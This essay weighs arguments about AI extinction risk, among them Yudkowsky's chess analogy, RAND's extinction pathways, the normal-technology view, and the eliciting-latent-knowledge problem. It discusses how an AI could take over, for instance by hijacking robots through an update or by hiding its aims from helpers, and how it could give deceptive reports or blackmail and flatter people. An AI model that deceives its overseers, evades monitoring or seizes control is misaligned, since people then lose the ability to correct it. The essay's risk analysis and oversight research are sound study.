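People have worried about unfamiliar dangers from AI since at least 2014. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* cites a warning that year by Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell that AI might develop "weapons we cannot even understand".

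In 2008 Yudkowsky used chess to explain how someone could expect such a thing without being able to describe it. A person who could predict each of Garry Kasparov's moves would have to play as well as Kasparov. But a much weaker player can still predict that Kasparov will win. Bostrom makes a related point in *Superintelligence*, where he says a superintelligence would not choose a plan that people today could see was bound to fail. The argument goes roughly as follows:

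1. A superintelligence would be better than people at finding ways to reach its goals.
2. Some of the best ways would probably be ones that people had not thought of.
3. People cannot prepare a specific defence against a strategy they have not thought of.
4. So if its goals conflicted with ours, we should expect it to win, even though we cannot say how.

The first three steps are reasonable, but the fourth needs more support. People can predict a winner in chess because ratings summarise the results of many earlier games. In the standard formula, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score an average of

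1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives about 0.99. Nobody has a comparable record of contests between superintelligences and humanity.

Chess players also start with equal pieces, but people would hold nearly all the land, factories and weapons at the start of a conflict with an AI. The best chess program would lose to a competent amateur if it started with only a king and two pawns. In some games, superior skill gives no advantage over a competent player. A superintelligence could do no better than draw at noughts and crosses against a person who knows how to play.

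Even in a closed game, being stronger on average doesn't guarantee victory, as KataGo's losses to an amateur showed.

Other differences between chess and the world favour the machine. Chess has a fixed set of pieces, while people invent new technologies all the time. A general who tried to list every possible attack on his capital in 1900 would have left out nuclear weapons, because nobody had discovered nuclear fission. He could have guessed that his list was incomplete, but he could not have known that this was missing.

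*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, uses the game of Go to argue that an AI need not think like a person, or be good at everything, to be dangerous. It would only need to solve a fairly short list of important problems that people cannot. The writer Kevin Kelly had objected that every mind has to trade some abilities against others. The essay replies that human brains use much of their capacity for staying alive and getting on with other people, and that a machine could give up those abilities for ones that matter more in a conflict.

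This is a good answer to Kelly, but it leaves open how a superintelligence would get the resources it needs. The essay accepts that a young superintelligence might first run into material shortages, then assumes that it overcomes them through "unspecified general villainy". That assumption removes the shortages, which are the handicap that makes the contest so unlike chess.

### Whether evidence could lower the estimate

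When someone shows that a particular route to disaster is blocked, others may reply that a superintelligence would find another. If this reply is always available, no list of blocked routes can reduce the estimated risk.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a broader complaint of this kind about Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that AI systems trained by current methods will develop preferences very unlike ours and, once they are powerful enough, kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. It also discounts friendly behaviour by today's models as evidence, because developers trained them to seem friendly. Barnett and his co-authors, who founded the AI company Mechanize, compare this to suspecting a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. They argue that the cookies could be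 part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people know from long experience that very few colleagues are poisoners, and nobody has such experience with superintelligences. But Barnett and colleagues are right that a theory that fits every possible observation isn't supported by any of them. If a system with hidden aims and a system without them would each pass a test 99% of the time, a pass is no evidence of which kind we have.

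A commenter on the article replied that a logical argument can identify a risk before any experiment confirms it. That is true, but people still need evidence to decide how likely the argument's premises are. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a superintelligence's aims would conflict with ours, a 30% chance that it would then get enough means to threaten everyone, and a 90% chance that it would then defeat every defence. The overall risk is about 8% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.9). The chess argument mainly supports the 90%, and raising that to 100% would increase the overall risk only to 9%. Evidence about aims or means could still greatly reduce the estimate.

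Yudkowsky could object that a clever enough system would also find unforeseen ways to get the means, so the 30% for means is too low. Researchers could partly test this by asking experts to list every route into a simulated network, then having AI systems of increasing ability attack it with limited resources. The chess argument would gain support if stronger systems increasingly won through routes missing from the list, and lose support if extra ability stopped helping once resources were tight.

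Yudkowsky and Soares think such tests have limited value because safety methods have to work the first time people face a system that could kill them all. Barnett and colleagues reply that power comes in degrees. Microsoft, for example, is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but cannot take over the world, and people could learn from AI systems at similar intermediate stages. Their reply is convincing for problems that appear early and gradually get worse, but less convincing for a problem that depends on a concept that weaker systems lacked.

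### RAND's list of pathways

Other researchers list ways that AI could cause a disaster and ask what each would require. RAND, an American research organisation, did this in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

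They examined three threats:

- **Nuclear war.** The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter.
- **Engineered disease.** A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team thought a combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone, but an AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. It could not rule this scenario out.
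- **Deliberate heating of the planet.** Ordinary climate change would leave some habitable places. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

The heating scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report as calling it "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although the team was unsure how AI would contribute.

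The team concluded that in all three cases an AI would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer says that an AI lacking any of these would fail, but that somebody might build one with all four, perhaps by accident.

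The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that RAND's team gave no reason why an advanced AI would restrict itself to these three methods. It said the researchers had tried to predict the plans of something much smarter than themselves. A commenter answered that even a superhuman system would have a limited set of tools, and asked the critics to name one strategy that RAND had missed.

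The critics could not name a strategy that nobody can think of, but the commenter's request was still reasonable, because a single example would have shown that the list was incomplete. Under RAND's method, one convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists. The list therefore gives a minimum set of dangers. The four requirements may be more useful than the scenarios, since many strategies not on the list would share some of them.

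Yudkowsky and Soares would dispute the requirement that an AI aim at extinction. On their account, it could kill people while pursuing something else, as builders destroy an anthill without having anything against ants. The RAND team looked at three methods that nobody could carry out on the necessary scale by accident, so its finding does not rule out other ways that extinction could happen as a side effect.

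The Observatory's other objection is that an AI would not have to kill everyone to take control. It points out that the Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or roughly 0.01% of the population. Once in control, an AI could take as long as it liked over anything else. The comparison shows that extinction is a poor measure of the danger. But the percentage is misleading, because the Germans had the means to do much more damage. Their army had already invaded and was threatening to bomb other cities.

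RAND and its critics also recommend different safeguards. Vermeer favours fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics. These measures help against any attacker, however it thinks. Another RAND publication, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), similarly argues for making resilience a core part of national AI strategy. Vermeer rejects shutting down AI development because people would lose benefits they care about to avoid a very uncertain disaster.

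The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, takes the opposite view in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). It thinks the current path carries an unacceptably high likelihood of extinction and wants governments to build the ability to halt dangerous AI work. A halt doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing a superintelligence's strategy, so it appeals to people who expect AI's thinking to go beyond human conceptual limits. But it is much harder to justify if familiar defences would be enough.

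### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that researchers should stop treating intelligence as the source of danger. They distinguish capability (what a system can do) from power (how far it can change its environment). On the superintelligence view, greater capability leads more or less automatically to greater power. Kalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, identifies this step as the main point of disagreement, because Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions and rules can prevent greater capability from leading to greater power.

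Narayanan and Kapoor expect powerful AI to spread slowly. They describe three stages, each with its own speed limits. In an example from the legal review journal Jotwell, building a better language model is invention, using it to make a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. In slides for a World Bank event, Narayanan cites self-driving cars, which took decades because developers had to learn from use on real roads.

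Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) says that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary, Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that people and organisations will remain in control, and that controlling AI will become a growing part of people's jobs.

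Narayanan and Kapoor think human limits matter less in most real tasks than they do in chess. Unlike the chess argument, their view leads to specific predictions. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Forecasting could have such a ceiling. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning on all the available evidence, and a forecaster's penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, counted as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A perfect forecaster says 70% and has an average penalty of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²). A team that says 60% averages 0.22, so perfect judgement improves the score by only 0.01. Better evidence could improve it much more. Someone who had secretly seen the votes could forecast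 the result with certainty and have no penalty.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied that there is no reason to expect evolution on the African savannah to have given people the best possible forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability doesn't depend only on biology, since people use polls, computers and even AI. They accept that better data would improve forecasts, but expect the people using it to improve too. Their argument holds if people can understand and use what the AI has found. If the AI's advantage came from a concept people couldn't grasp, a human team could copy its forecasts but not match them independently.

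Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI outperformed both debaters and canvassers, which is early evidence against the prediction about persuasion. But few people would say that giving to charity goes against a donor's interests, so the prediction has not clearly failed.

Some critics accept that AI will spread gradually but deny that this makes it normal. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that a gradual change can still be unlike any that earlier technologies caused. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) describes AI as much less knowable than electricity or the internet. Kalish expects the profit motive and US-China rivalry to weaken the barriers that slow adoption. The journalist Derek Thompson sees self-improvement as another difference, since cars changed the world but did not improve themselves.

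Narayanan and Kapoor answer Thompson well when the barrier is physical, since a system that redesigns itself still has to wait for a five-year medical trial. Their argument is weaker when the barrier is a human decision, because a company under pressure can give an AI access to its accounts in minutes. They also say that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are a counterexample, since OpenAI had been trying to keep them isolated.

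### Danger without new concepts

If AI systems thought only in human concepts, people would have a better chance of predicting what they might do, but not necessarily of stopping it. A developer who ran 1,000 copies of an expert-level system day and night at ten times human speed would get as much work from them as from 30,000 experts on eight-hour shifts. Even if none of the copies had an idea the experts lacked, defenders who recognised every method might still have too little time to respond.

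The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) remarks in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that if intelligence meant the ability to achieve goals across many areas, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin's power came from a party, a police force and millions of people who carried out his orders. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power, but it also means that an agent with ordinary ideas can do terrible harm once it controls an organisation.

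An AI might gain the ability to act in the physical world just as suddenly. RAND warns in a paper on robotics that a single software update could put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control. An AI that took them over would not have to build factories or recruit helpers, and the security of the update process would matter more than how the AI thought.

People may also hand over control voluntarily. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* discusses an interview in which Narayanan seems to describe company heads leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI. They would still have the formal power to refuse its advice, but a manager whose competitors all followed such advice could find refusing expensive. One expert quoted in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* expects that humanity could lose control either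 quickly, to a rogue AI, or gradually, in this way. An off switch gives little protection against a gradual loss of control if people depend too heavily on the system to turn it off.

The AI doesn't have to disobey anyone, either. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* gives the example of people using obedient AI systems to fight an unusually destructive war.

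### New concepts without hostility

A mind with concepts that people lack would not necessarily want to harm people. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A system could use a concept inaccessible to people to cure diseases, and another could use familiar concepts to spread them.

The thesis doesn't imply that such a system would be safe either. Bostrom also argues that money, computing power and continued existence are useful for most goals, so systems with very different aims might all compete with people for resources. Human-like aims would not remove this competition. Barnett and colleagues say that the bad behaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite, such as blackmail and flattery, looks human rather than alien. A commenter on their article replied that a single person who became superintelligent could also cause a disaster,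 because people want different things and are often selfish.

New concepts can create a different problem for a system trying to do what people asked. People state their goals using the concepts they have, and a better concept can make an old instruction unclear. For most of history, doctors could treat a stopped heart as the end of life. Once machines could keep a heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working, an instruction to keep a patient alive became ambiguous. Doctors and lawmakers had to decide what they cared about, and many countries adopted brain death as a standard.

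A superintelligence might meet such cases constantly, perhaps involving concepts it could not explain to people. Even without any hostile aim, it could choose an interpretation that its users would have rejected if they had understood the alternatives. Stopping to ask them would be a safeguard only if it could describe the choice in a way they understood.

### Overseeing a system with unfamiliar concepts

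People who supervise an AI system usually rely on its reports, which may leave out something important, either because the system is being deceptive or because there are no human words for it. Models already contain patterns that researchers cannot name, although many of these may only track routine details of the computation.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described the problem in a 2021 report on *eliciting latent knowledge*, which means getting a system to reveal what it has worked out. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor network learns to predict what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The footage would look as if the diamond were still there, but the predictor might have had to represent the theft to predict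 that footage.

To find out what the predictor knows, people train another network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" They can train it only on cases in which they know the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well in those cases:

- A *direct translator* says what the predictor's activity implies about the diamond.
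- A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the footage would believe, and says that.

The two reporters, the translator and the simulator, give different answers only when the footage fools people, and people who have been fooled cannot label those cases correctly. More training of the same kind therefore won't help. If a learner gives more weight to simpler hypotheses, as AIXI does, and the translator takes 1,000 bits to describe and the simulator 980, the learner starts out favouring the simulator by 2²⁰ (about a million) to one, and cases on which the two agree never change those odds.

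Unfamiliar concepts make this worse. If the predictor has an internal pattern that corresponds to "diamond", the translator only has to read that pattern. If the predictor represents the world differently, the translator has to rebuild the human concept from unfamiliar parts, which takes a longer description. The simulator needs a model of how people form beliefs, which doesn't necessarily become more complicated as the predictor's concepts become stranger.

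Collin Burns and colleagues tried a method in 2022 that needs no correct answers. They looked for a direction in a language model's activity that treats a statement and its negation consistently. If a probe gives the statement a probability *p* and the negation a probability *q*, training reduces

(*p* − (1 − *q*))² + min(*p*, *q*)²

where the first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1, and the second penalises indecision. Values of 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25. Across several models, the method was on average about four percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly.

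In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed that other things besides truth are consistent in this way. When a prompt included a character's opinion, the method sometimes found that opinion instead of the truth. What a person would believe is also consistent, so the method cannot by itself distinguish the translator from the simulator. It also tests only statements that people can write down.

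Supervisors can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In September 2026, OpenAI said its models' reasoning was becoming harder to monitor. This trend would make oversight harder whatever its cause, but it would not show that the models were using concepts people lack, because a model could also leave familiar steps out of what it writes.

Supervisors don't need to understand every concept an AI uses. An airline passenger can ask whether the plane will land safely without knowing any aerodynamics, and people could ask an AI whether a plan would kill anyone or stop them from switching the AI off. They would need a way of faithfully translating what the AI knows, but only into concepts they already have. These questions would still miss any harm that people could not describe or had not thought to ask about.

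Supervisors could instead approve only plans whose workings they understand. They would depend less on the system's honesty, but they would lose much of the benefit of ideas people had not thought of. Such a rule would have rejected AlphaGo's move 37. Supervisors could reduce this loss by first trying an unexplained plan where they can measure and undo its effects, as in a game or a small experiment. They could not do this with a plan whose effects are permanent or take decades to appear.
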